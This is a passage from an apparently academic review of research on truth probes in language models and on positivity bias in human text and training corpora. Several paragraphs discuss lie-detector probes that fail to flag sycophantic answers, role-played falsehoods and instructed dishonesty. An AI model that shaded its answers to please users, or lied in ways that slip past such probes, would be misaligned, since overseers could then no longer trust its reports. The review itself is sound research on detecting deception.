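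Their experiment with artificial arithmetic gives clearer support. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and each equation began with a token naming its author. When some authors in the training data used the true meanings throughout, a small transformer predicted that another truthful author would also use the true meaning of an operator that had never appeared with that author in training. When no such group existed, it predicted the false meaning even for the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training data had used the false one. Probes could also recover both the true and false answers from the activations, whoever the author was. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one according to its estimate of the author.

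The two explanations predict different kinds of signal. A persona signal describes the source and may consist largely of style. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind it could be spurious. Ravfogel and colleagues removed every stylistic cue, so their networks had to compare each attribute with a memorized fact. Real text contains both kinds of signal, and a model could use whichever is more informative at a given point.

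### How far truth probes generalize

If a model has a truth signal of its own, a probe fitted to one kind of statement should work on others. Marks and Tegmark gave early evidence that truth directions carry over between topics and sentence structures, but probes trained only on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to two directions, as Poulis and colleagues recount. A general direction separates true from false in every sentence, while a polarity-dependent one reverses under negation. In symbols:

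activation ≈ average + τ·*g* + τ·*p*·*d*

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *p* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, *g* is the general direction and *d* the polarity-dependent one. In affirmative sentences *p* is always 1, so a probe trained on them alone finds *g* + *d*. If the two directions are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is τ(|*g*|² − |*d*|²). The probe works when the general direction is stronger, fails when the two are equal and gives reversed answers when the polarity-dependent direction is stronger.

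This explains why early-layer probes ranked false statements about Paris and Australia above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions were about equally strong at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and that the general one became dominant in later layers. They conclude that the pair reflects a stage in the model's processing. At least for simple facts, the model therefore separates truth from affirmation in later layers.

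The general direction also has limits. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation transferred well to statements about cities, scoring 0.96, but probes trained on simple facts did badly on statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present in a direction that the first probe had missed. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without a question.

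More varied or realistic training data doesn't always give a better probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared probes on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that simple statements contain fewer features other than truth for a probe to pick up.

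Unusual wording weakens the signal itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the film character Yoda, negated them and translated them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes on each altered version, so poor scores could not result from training a probe on one wording and testing it on another. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording became less like the model's training data, even for questions that the model had answered correctly. One would expect this if a model judges truth by comparing a statement with a recalled fact and unfamiliar wording makes the fact harder to recall.

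Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of right and wrong conduct. Probes trained on any one kind generally worked on the others. The transfer between facts and conduct counts against the view that truth has a signal of its own, because a sentence about a good deed is no truer than one about a bad deed. But their example of good conduct is "I told the jury the correct information", so the two categories overlap.

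Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality. After removing the directions shared by all the kinds of statement, they found others that separated true from false for one kind but performed close to chance on the rest. When used to steer the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, most of these specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. A direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones across many subjects may therefore play little part in how the model chooses an answer.

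The same probes almost completely failed to detect when a model changed its answer to please a user, scoring about 0.55. They did no better when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this second test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies, because true statements broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracked only whether statements were true would have scored close to 0, so a score near chance suggests the prompt disturbed the probe's reading.

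von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes track when they fail in this way. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them written in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They used only questions that each model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the characters' false answers, especially when the true answers appeared under the same role-play instruction.

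They then built three tests in which the false answer had a property that usually accompanies truth. In the first, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The false answer, "[11]", followed the instruction, and the true one, "(13)", did not. In another, the false answer was more probable than the true one, and in the third it matched what the character privately believed. Every existing probe failed at least one test.

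A probe that labels obedient answers as true resembles the confusion that the mixing view describes, since following an instruction is a way of going along with somebody. But the error appears to come from the probes' training data. When von Klinski and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, it passed all three tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise collects cases in which a probe fails although a linear readout could still recover the information. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a separate truth signal, and its success does little to show that the signal is clean.

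### Tone clusters too

The argument from co-occurrence also applies to properties other than truth, because the derivation of H₂(ρ) does not depend on T being truth. If T recorded whether a text was cheerful or gloomy, and that affected which words came next, inferring T would lower the loss in the same way. In a film review, for example, one glowing sentence makes another more likely. Formality, political outlook and dialect also cluster by author. The incentive to lower the loss therefore gives a model the same reason to track tone as to track truth.

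A model can track both truth and tone without mixing them, but it risks mixing them when its sources differ in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a corpus is reports, in which 90% of statements are true and 40% are glowing, and half is advertisements, in which 50% are true and 90% are glowing. Suppose also that truth and tone are independent within each kind of text. A model that can't check a statement should still use its tone to guess its source, and so estimate a 62% chance that a glowing statement is true, compared with 84% for any other statement.

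In this example, pleasantness is evidence against truth. Clustering by source can link pleasantness and truth either positively or negatively, so it doesn't by itself predict the mixture of truth with goodness that Lu and colleagues propose. That prediction would require reliable sources to be more positive than unreliable ones, which is a separate claim about the corpus.

Training also favors keeping the truth signal separate from tone where the model knows the facts. Suppose the four-token language gained a tone token that matched T in 90% of texts, with half the texts true. A network that relied on tone alone would still be missing about 0.47 bits of the one bit that T provides. Checking the first attribute against memory would recover almost all of the missing information, and the tone token would then add almost nothing.

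The network would probably learn to use tone first, since reading one token requires no memorized facts and the truth signal took thousands of batches to appear. It is unknown whether the network would later drop this shortcut or blend tone with the truth signal, because Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately left tone out of their language.

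## The view that the overlap is part of what words mean

Many ordinary English words carry tone, which an invented language can leave out. Calling somebody kind, for example, describes how they treat people and also praises them. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore suggest that overlap between qualities such as kindness and goodness inside a model may be a "feature" and not a "bug". If a model's direction for kindness were at right angles to its direction for goodness, the model would fail to capture part of what "kind" means.

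### Three dimensions of word meaning

Osgood, who later proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis with Boucher, described the semantic differential with two other psychologists in 1957. In this method, people rate words on many scales between opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, and researchers look for scales whose ratings rise and fall together. Ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales can usually be reduced to three dimensions with little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation accounts for the most variation, so how good or bad a word is rated is the best single guide to its other ratings. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) matches the three dimensions with valence, dominance and arousal, which psychologists use to describe emotions.

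These are averages over many words, and the links can differ between kinds of things. In a thesis on the method, Darnell proposed that even scales classed as non-evaluative can separate good from bad for some concepts. Hardness is good in a helmet but bad in a pillow, so one fixed angle between "hard" and "good" can't represent both.

### The same pattern in a model's vocabulary

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for these dimensions in Gemma-3, a family of open models from Google. They used the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before it processes a text. They compared these with the survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. They kept 301 words that the models store as single tokens, and 28 scales.

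For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". They subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, rescaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them. A word's position on the scale was its cosine similarity with the resulting direction. The correlation between these positions and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

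Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in the positions, compared with about 11% if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The largest component was evaluation in all three sizes of Gemma, and the bad–good scale contributed most to it. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, since its main scales were blank–colorful and bland–savory, and the third roughly matched activity. Evaluation is therefore the dimension on which the models match the survey most closely.

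Scales that correlated with each other in the survey also tended to do so in the models. Across all pairs of scales, the correlations in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma correlated with those in the survey at 0.82. This figure is not a measure of whether the model mixes qualities too much, because it would be the same if every correlation in the model were 0.2 higher. But Kozlowski and colleagues report that the model's correlations were lower than the survey's, so on single words the model seems to mix these qualities less than people do. Noise in the words' positions would also lower the model's correlations, however.

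To test whether the overlap carries information, Kozlowski and colleagues removed much of it by whitening, which multiplies each embedding by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth, and they conclude that the overlap faithfully reflects meaning. The drop is decent evidence that whitening discards something people use when they rate words. However, whitening also enlarges directions along which the vocabulary barely varies, and these may contain mostly noise, which could explain part of the drop.

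The overlap affects what the models write. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word along one scale and asked the model to rate it on another, the rating shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. For instance, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also makes the model rate it as more "kind". In the smallest model, ratings shifted by about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of scales.

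In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline found similar structure in the middle layers of two Llama models. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variance among 32 directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The difference fits the idea that overlap shrinks when a network has more capacity, but two models are too few to establish it.

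### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish" thick, and words such as "good" and "wrong" thin. Väyrynen explains the contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Calling an act selfish normally condemns it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's.

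Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that fact and value are entangled in words such as "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has already criticized the teacher, and can't add "and a good man" without explanation. Yet a historian can use the same word to report that a monarch was exceptionally cruel.

Putnam also argues that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. "Causing deep suffering" doesn't work, because surgeons caused great pain before anesthetics but weren't normally being cruel. Conversely, someone who corrupts a young person to stop them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

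The philosopher John McDowell argued more generally that an outsider who didn't understand what a community valued could not work out how its members would apply their evaluative words to new cases. A language model has to do something very similar when it predicts where writers will use "cruel", so if McDowell is right, tracking people's evaluations helps it make those predictions. Tracking values is different from sharing them, though, and Putnam holds that nobody could acquire a concept like cruelty without sharing the relevant point of view at some time. He adds that using the concept well requires a continuing ability to identify with that point of view, at least in imagination.

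Other philosophers hold that description and evaluation are separate parts of a thick word's meaning. R. M. Hare gave the example of a boy who hits a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher calls the blow rude, and the boy later admits to his classmate, with a grin, that it was rude. Hare took this to show that one can accept the description without condemning the act. Putnam replied that rudeness can count against an act and still be outweighed by something else.

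Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, separate description from evaluation more carefully. They analyze a courageous act as one that is good because the person accepts harm, or a risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. Goodness is a distinct component of this analysis, but the description also mentions goods, so an outsider who didn't know what the community counted as good still couldn't apply the word. The account therefore accommodates McDowell's observation without making the meaning indivisible.

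A model could have overlapping directions on either account. If Elstein and Hurka are right, it might store a description of risk-taking separately from goodness and add the two to represent "courageous". Subtracting goodness would then leave the description intact. If Putnam is right, subtracting goodness would damage the model's ability to identify which acts are courageous.

Thick words also make it hard to keep valence out of a direction built from opposites. Researchers would need pairs of words with similar descriptive meanings but opposite evaluations. "Courageous" and "reckless" come close, since both imply a willingness to take risks, but "cruel" has no obvious favourable partner.

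### How speakers treat these words

*Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021) tested how firmly evaluation attaches to thick words. The study gave 779 English speakers sentences in which a speaker says something and then takes back part of what it conveys, for example that Amy's behaviour was rude, "but by that I am not saying something negative". Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

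| What the speaker takes back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word's definition | It's a couch, but not necessarily furniture | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word | Her behaviour was rude, but not necessarily bad | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word | Her behaviour was friendly, but not necessarily good | 5.98 |
| Something a phrase usually suggests | She ate some of the cookies, but perhaps all of them | 3.04 |

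Taking back the condemnation in a negative word was almost as contradictory as denying part of a definition. This supports the idea that evaluation is part of what such words mean, though it doesn't show whether the evaluative and descriptive parts can be separated. The result was weaker for positive words, possibly because it is easier to imagine someone being too honest than too cruel, or because people are less forgiving of a speaker who retracts an insult than of one who retracts a compliment.

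Among the twelve thick words, "cruel" scored highest for behaviour, at 8.05, and "honest" lowest, at 5.12. Väyrynen notes that it may be vague whether "honest" is evaluative or purely descriptive. The tested word most closely related to truth therefore has the weakest connection to approval. This is only one word, but it counts against extending conclusions about "cruel" to truth.

Evaluation also differs from pleasantness. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) point out that a widely used sentiment dictionary gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score, +0.76. Calling a day sunny doesn't express approval of it the way calling a person honest usually does.

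To find a better marker of evaluation, Reuter and colleagues counted how often "truly" and "really" come before 45 adjectives in a large corpus of American English. By their figures, "truly" comes before the 26 evaluative adjectives about 1.3 times per thousand uses on average, and before the other 19, such as "sunny", "empty" and "wooden", 0.1 times. So a word for truth is associated with evaluation in ordinary text.

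But "truly" is used with unfavourable adjectives at least as readily as with favourable ones, averaging 1.6 per thousand against 1.1, and "awful" takes it about five times as often as "great" does. A model that learned this pattern would associate "truly" with strong opinions and have no reason to associate it with goodness.

### Truth belongs to statements

The semantic view explains why "kind" and "soft" overlap. People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and a model that reproduces the association has learned something about English. But a plain factual claim such as "The city of Paris is in France" contains no word that both describes and evaluates, so overlapping word meanings don't explain why a model would place its truth near goodness.

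The explanation fails even for statements that contain thick words. If "The monarch was exceptionally cruel" is true, that reflects badly on the monarch. The evaluation applies to the person described, while truth depends on whether the description fits. A competent reader must be able to judge the statement true and the monarch terrible, however closely "cruel" links description with condemnation.

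The surveys can't show whether a model confuses true statements with good ones. None of the scales that Kozlowski and colleagues discuss in their study of embeddings concerns truth or honesty. Kozlowski and Boutyline included true–untrue in the follow-up, and they raise the possibility that true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous share a small number of dimensions. But people and models rated single words on that scale, such as "army" and "city". A word alone makes no claim, so a high rating probably means something like "genuine" or "dependable". Overlap between that scale and good–bad would therefore show only that the word "true" has favourable associations.

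Putnam doesn't merge truth with goodness either. He argues that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories. But he distinguishes these epistemic values, which guide people towards a right description of the world, from ethical ones. He also keeps a modest distinction between ethical and other judgments, which he compares to the one between chemistry and other subjects.

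A defender of the semantic view could reply that being correct is one way of being good. A true answer is usually a good answer, and English speakers call it one. This would justify some overlap between truth and approval of an *answer*, but not between truth and the moral goodness of what the answer describes, since an accurate account of a massacre is a good answer even though the massacre was terrible.

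### People as the standard

The semantic view does supply a useful test: overlap is an error only where it exceeds what competent speakers show. To apply it, a researcher can ask people to rate a set of items on two qualities, calculate the correlation, and compare it with the correlation between the model's readings for the same items. The excess is

excess overlap = *r*(model) − *r*(people)

By this standard, the overlap between "kind" and "soft" need not be a mistake. But people's ratings of moral and grammatical goodness correlated at only 0.05, so nearly any sizeable correlation between the two in a model is too high, and Cho and colleagues did find that models mix them.

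A cosine can't take the place of *r*(model). If *a* and *b* are the directions for two qualities and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the readings is

*r* = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

The correlation between readings along *a* and *b* equals the cosine between the two directions if the activations vary equally in every direction, as they do after whitening, but generally not otherwise. Readings along two perpendicular directions can still be strongly correlated if the two qualities vary together across the items. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore not directly comparable with a correlation of 0.2 in a survey.

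Noise in the model's readings can hide the fact that the model mixes the qualities more than people do. If only half the variance in each reading is signal, an underlying correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. The model might then seem to match people when it actually mixes the qualities twice as much. Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating the readings with different wordings.

Ratings also depend on which speakers are surveyed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who reject a certain kind of sexual morality often avoid the words "chaste" and "lewd" altogether. Their ratings would therefore differ from those of people who accept that morality. A baseline from American survey respondents describes only their associations, and a model trained on text from many countries could differ from it without being wrong.

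For truth, the standard must also include the facts, because speakers collectively settle what "cruel" means but not which city is the capital of Australia. If people tended to rate flattering claims as truer, a model that copied them would have no excess overlap but would still be wrong. A fair test would use familiar facts and falsehoods, balanced for pleasantness, so that people who judge them correctly show no correlation between truth and pleasantness. A clear correlation between the model's readings for truth and pleasantness would then need an explanation other than the meanings of the words.

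## How positive human text is, and what that can explain

In 1969, the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which holds that people use positive words more often, more diversely and more easily than negative ones. *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* quotes their claim that people tend to look on, and talk about, "the bright side of life".

Their evidence came from small studies in several languages. Some of it showed that languages attach negative affixes to positive words more often than to negative ones. English has "unkind" but not "uncruel", although there are exceptions such as "unharmed". The pattern suggests that speakers treat the positive state as normal and name the negative state as a departure from it.

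The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues later looked for such habits in 20 other languages. *How language reflects the balance of good and bad in the world* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that, for eight sample adjectives, the convention was to put the positive word before its opposite, as in "good and bad", in 83.9% of cases. But Rozin's team interviewed only one speaker of each language, and neither word order nor affixes can show how positive a body of text is.

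### A positive vocabulary and a preference for positive words

Later studies measured text directly and tested two claims that are easy to confuse: that most of a language's common words are positive, and that people use positive words more often than negative ones. If a language had ten equally common words and seven were positive, its text would be 70% positive even though speakers showed no preference for positive words. If five words were positive and five negative, but speakers used each positive word twice as often as each negative one, the text would be 67% positive even though the vocabulary was balanced.

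A formula separates the two contributions. If *p*(*w*) is the share of a text that consists of the word *w*, *v*(*w*) is the word's valence and *N* is the number of different words, then

Σ *p*(*w*)·*v*(*w*) = *v̄* + *N*·cov(*p*, *v*)

The left side is the average valence of running text, which is what a language model is trained on. On the right, *v̄* is the average valence when each distinct word counts once, and the covariance is above zero when positive words tend to be more frequent.

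Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) focused on vocabulary in *Positivity of the English language*. They took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four collections (Twitter, Google Books, the New York Times and song lyrics) and merged them into a list of 10,222 words. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how happy each word made them feel, from 1 (least happy) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most happy). Each word received 50 ratings. "Laughter" had the highest average, 8.50, and "terrorist" the lowest, 1.30.

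Words with an average rating above 5 made up 79% of the list for books, 78% for the New York Times, 72% for Twitter and 64% for song lyrics. These percentages make the bias look stronger than it is, because they count a word as positive even if it barely exceeds 5, as "been" and "other" do at 5.04. The group's trend lines put the average common word at about 5.5 in books and 5.3 in lyrics. So a clear majority of common English words are positive, but the typical one is only slightly so.

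Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, extended the work to ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Russian. The team, which overlaps with Kloumann's, drew on 24 corpora of books, news, social media, web pages, subtitles and lyrics. Native speakers rated about 10,000 words per language, again 50 times each, for about five million ratings in total. The median word scored above 5 in every corpus. The ratings also agreed well across languages, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 between pairs of languages for words that Google Translate could convert to the other language and back unchanged.

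The rarer words in these lists were nearly as positive as the most common ones. The average score typically fell by about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. In terms of the formula, Dodds and colleagues found a positive *v̄* and only a weak tendency for positive words to be more frequent.

Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, reached almost the opposite result using three lists of emotional words, which psychologists had compiled to spread evenly from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Garcia and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and took each word's frequency from a Google collection of a trillion words of web text.

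| Language | Words | Average valence, counting each word once | Average valence, weighted by use | Correlation of valence with self-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,034 | 0.048 | 0.314 | −0.37 |
| German | 2,902 | 0.021 | 0.200 | −0.33 |
| Spanish | 1,034 | −0.065 | 0.238 | −0.40 |

The compilers balanced the lists, so *v̄* is near zero by design and these data can't show whether most common words are positive. But nearly all of the English average of 0.314 comes from the covariance term, which means people use the pleasant words on the lists more often than the unpleasant ones.

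The last column uses self-information, a measure of how surprising a word is:

*I*(*w*) = −log *P*(*w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is the word's share of all the words in the corpus. Rozin's team found "good" 795 times and "bad" 153 times per million words of English. With logarithms to base 2, "good" carries about 10.3 bits and "bad" about 12.7. The correlations in the table are negative because pleasant words tend to be more common and so carry less information. Valence accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in self-information, so many words don't fit the pattern. "Party" and "sunrise" have the same valence, but "party" is about 21 times as common.

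A word's self-information is also the loss a language model would incur on it if the model ignored context and predicted every word at its overall frequency. Such a model would therefore favour positive words. Context weakens this preference. For example, "violent" is much less surprising after "dangerous murderers are" than after "fluffy bunnies are". When Garcia and colleagues estimated information from sequences of four words, its correlation with valence shrank to −0.25 in English, −0.16 in Spanish and −0.05 in German. They note that these estimates are less accurate, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a general preference for pleasant words probably does little to improve the predictions of a model that uses thousands of words of context.

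### The dispute over ratings and frequency

Garcia and colleagues argued that the survey itself could have made the vocabulary look positive. People who don't know or care about a question tend to agree with it, and they may also want to appear happy. Kloumann and colleagues had reported no procedure for discarding careless raters, although another experiment on Mechanical Turk had to discard up to half of its participants. They had also asked raters how happy a word made them feel, which is not quite the same as asking how pleasant the word is.

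In 2015, Garcia and colleagues made related criticisms of the ten-language study in a letter to the journal that had published it. They found that ratings leaned positive for function words, grammatical words such as "the" and "of" that ought to be neutral. In *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015), Dodds, Clark and colleagues answered that the list of function words included "greatest", at 7.26, and "worst", at 2.10. Neutral words scored close to the midpoint of 5, with "the" at 4.98 and "of" at 4.94. If raters simply preferred the happy end of the scale, these words would have scored higher too.

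The letter also compared the English ratings with those from a separate survey by the psychologists Warriner and Kuperman. The median in the ten-language study was 0.28 points higher, but the two surveys covered different words. For the words they shared, the gap was 0.07. Warriner and Kuperman had reversed the scale, so that 1 meant happy and 9 unhappy. A preference for high numbers would therefore have raised happiness scores in one survey and lowered them in the other. The close agreement is good evidence against such a preference, though it can't rule out that raters wanted to appear cheerful, which would affect both surveys in the same direction.

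The argument about frequency is harder to follow because each side measured it differently. Garcia and colleagues compared a word's score with the logarithm of its frequency and found that a word ten times as common scored 0.089 points higher. Dodds and colleagues compared the score with the word's rank in the list and found that it fell by 0.00003 points per place. Both results show that more common words tend to score higher, although Dodds and colleagues drew attention to the slopes' opposite signs. The signs differ because rank 1 is the most common word, so rank numbers rise as frequency falls.

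The two groups differ on the size of the effect, but it is small either way. If a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, a rough regularity called Zipf's law, the slope from Garcia's group amounts to a difference of about 0.33 points on the nine-point scale between the most common word and the 5,000th. The slope from Dodds's group amounts to 0.15. In their reply, Dodds's group also fairly criticizes the data behind the larger figure. Garcia's group had matched the merged English list to the frequencies in Google Books, so the regression included Twitter words such as "lolz" and "tweeps" that hardly belong in books.

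The average valence of running text depends heavily on a few very common words, so neither slope measures it. Under Zipf's law, the 100 most common words in a list of 5,000 would supply 57% of all occurrences, but they are only 2% of the points in a regression. Many of them are function words with ratings close to neutral. Most of the words a model processes are therefore close to neutral, and the positivity bias comes from the rest.

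Both main findings still hold. Most common words are positive in every corpus that Dodds and colleagues examined, and the survey method alone probably didn't produce this. Among words with clear emotional content, people use the positive ones more. In their reply, Dodds and colleagues dismiss the study by Garcia's group for misusing a formula from information theory. But that formula concerns the information a word carries in context, and the weighted averages and correlations in the table don't depend on it.

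The two findings are probably connected. Kloumann and Dodds chose words by frequency. If people use positive words more often, choosing this way produces a list with more positive words than negative ones, even from a balanced dictionary. It also removes rare words such as "distressed", which occurs 1.6 times per million words, and so hides much of the relation between frequency and valence. Both patterns can appear together when researchers simply count words. *CIDER* (2023) found that collections of tweets contained more distinct positive words than negative ones, and that positive words also occurred more often.

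### What counts as a positive word

The ratings make valence harder to separate from polarity because raters scored negation words well below neutral, giving "not" 3.86, "no" 3.48 and "never" 3.34. A method that averages word ratings will therefore score a denial as more negative than the matching affirmation, even when the sentence denies something bad. "The dog is not dangerous" would score lower than "The dog is dangerous". Any study that uses such scores to test whether negativity goes with denial will find some association from the negation words alone.

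"Truly" scored 6.86, about as high as "well", even though writers also use it freely with negative adjectives. People who see the word alone apparently think of its more positive uses. Other words have several meanings, but their ratings reflect only one. Raters took "lying" to mean telling falsehoods rather than reclining. When Dodds and colleagues charted the mood of *Moby Dick*, they had to exclude "cried", which mostly means "shouted" in that novel, and "Coffin", which is a surname.

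Some positive words are also poor indicators of how people feel. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compared tweets from American counties with surveys of well-being. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive-emotion words that one widely used dictionary detected, and reported well-being tended to be lower in counties where people used them more. Removing very frequent words like these changed the correlation between the dictionary's scores and reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

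Dodds's own group has since reinterpreted the bias. Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Ousiometrics*, reanalysed ratings of more than 20,000 English words and phrases for valence, arousal and dominance. They found that two other axes, from weak to powerful and from safe to dangerous, fitted the use of words in real text better. The axis from bad to good lies halfway between them:

goodness = (power − danger) / √2

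They then weighted the words by their use in English fiction, Jane Austen's novels, the Sherlock Holmes stories, the New York Times, Wikipedia, talk radio and Twitter. All of these leaned clearly towards safe words but hardly at all towards powerful ones. If the average power is 0 and the average danger is −*d*, the average goodness is *d*/√2. Text can therefore appear positive merely because it contains few dangerous words. Dodds and colleagues call this a "safety bias" and treat positivity as its projection onto the axis from bad to good.

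A word can score as good without expressing approval. "Be" scores about 0 for power and −0.30 for danger, which gives it a goodness score of about 0.21, but writing "be" doesn't praise anything. This weakens a possible argument for the mixing view. If approving language dominated human text, a model would constantly see approval next to ordinary statements, but if the text scored as positive because it had few words for danger, the model would have much less opportunity to connect approval with anything.

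### Why people use more positive words

Garcia and colleagues suggest that positive language persists because it strengthens social ties. Phrases such as "Have a nice day" maintain relationships without conveying much, whereas people use negative words to pass on urgent news about threats. This fits the finding that positive words carry less information. But if sociability were the main cause, messages between people might be expected to be more positive than edited prose. In English, the word lists for books and the New York Times instead have a larger share of positive words than the list for Twitter, though in Russian, Twitter has the higher median. The explanation may be right about conversation but not explain why kinds of text differ.

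Rozin and colleagues propose that people mention good events more often than bad ones because good events are more common. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Find Word Optimism Is Linked to National Misery* describes a study in which the positivity of language varied with national happiness over time. This is consistent with the proposal, but the link could also arise if people's mood affected their choice of words while events stayed the same.

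Rozin's team adds that bad events, though rarer, are more varied. English has "murderer", "accident" and "risk" but no everyday opposites for them, and the same gaps appeared in nearly all of the 20 languages. *The Role of Emotional Valence* cites a similar idea, that negative emotions differ more from one another than positive ones do, as a possible reason why people recognize positive expressions faster. If bad things need many specific words, each of those words will be rare, which would produce the pattern that Garcia and colleagues measured.

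Variety also helps to explain the main evidence against a positivity bias. ABC News, in *Study: Negative Words Dominate Language*, reported Robert Schrauf's finding that people know more words for negative emotions than for positive ones. Studies of 37 languages had identified seven emotion words with very similar meanings everywhere. Only joy is positive, and the other six are fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. But these findings are about which emotions people can name, not how often they write about them, so the vocabulary for feelings can be mostly negative while everyday text is mostly positive.

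News is a harder test because it reports so many disasters and crimes. "War", "cancer", "murder" and "terrorist" are all among the 5,000 most common words in the New York Times, yet 78% of the words on that list are positive. A report of a killing may also mention a family, a home and a birthday. The positive share therefore shows that even grim articles consist largely of words that people find neutral or mildly pleasant when they see them alone, not that most of the news is good.

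Positivity also varies within novels. Dodds and colleagues tracked the average score of emotional words through *Moby Dick*, *Crime and Punishment* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. All three had high and low stretches, and some passages fell below neutral. They write that their conclusion is about language as a whole and doesn't imply that every text leans positive.

### The text that trains language models

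The training data of language models includes books, news, Wikipedia and web pages, so some positivity bias very probably carries over. How much is less clear, because developers select and filter their data and add material with little emotional tone, such as computer code. There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the overall positivity of a current pretraining corpus, although several studies have made partial measurements.

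Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, came closest. They calculated a sentiment score, among many other features, for each document in two large public datasets, C4 (cleaned web pages) and the Pile (22 sources, from books to legal texts). Their main findings concern length, readability, quality, toxicity and personal information, and include no general result about tone.

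*The Pile* (2021) measured sentiment in its corpus only around mentions of certain groups of people. The words near phrases such as "black man" or "white woman" were negative on average for every racial group in the analysis. The paper suggests that this is because news reports often describe suspects in this way. A corpus can therefore be positive overall but negative around particular subjects, and a model learns both patterns.

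Corpora also differ in emotional tone. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared the training text of BERT, an early language model, with the BabyLM corpus, a much smaller collection meant to resemble the language that children encounter. An automatic classifier labeled fewer sentences in the BabyLM text as neutral. For most of the social groups studied, sentences about the group were also more negative on balance than in BERT's text. Yet the BabyLM text scored higher for joy and surprise, so a more emotional corpus can contain more positive feeling as well as more negative feeling.

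Researchers can also examine what a trained model writes. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) gave models the beginnings of texts about people of different ethnicities and compared the continuations with Wikipedia. Models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, tended to be more positive than Wikipedia about every group. One of them also became slightly more negative about men. The web pages may have been more positive than Wikipedia, or the models may have exaggerated a small difference, but we can't tell which without measuring FineWeb itself.

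*SentiBench* (2015) compared two dozen automatic methods for classifying sentiment and found that most handled positive sentences better than negative or neutral ones. Some methods favor positive labels by design. A corpus could therefore appear positive partly because of the software, and people would need to rate a sample of its sentences before anyone could trust the overall score.

### What filtering does to tone

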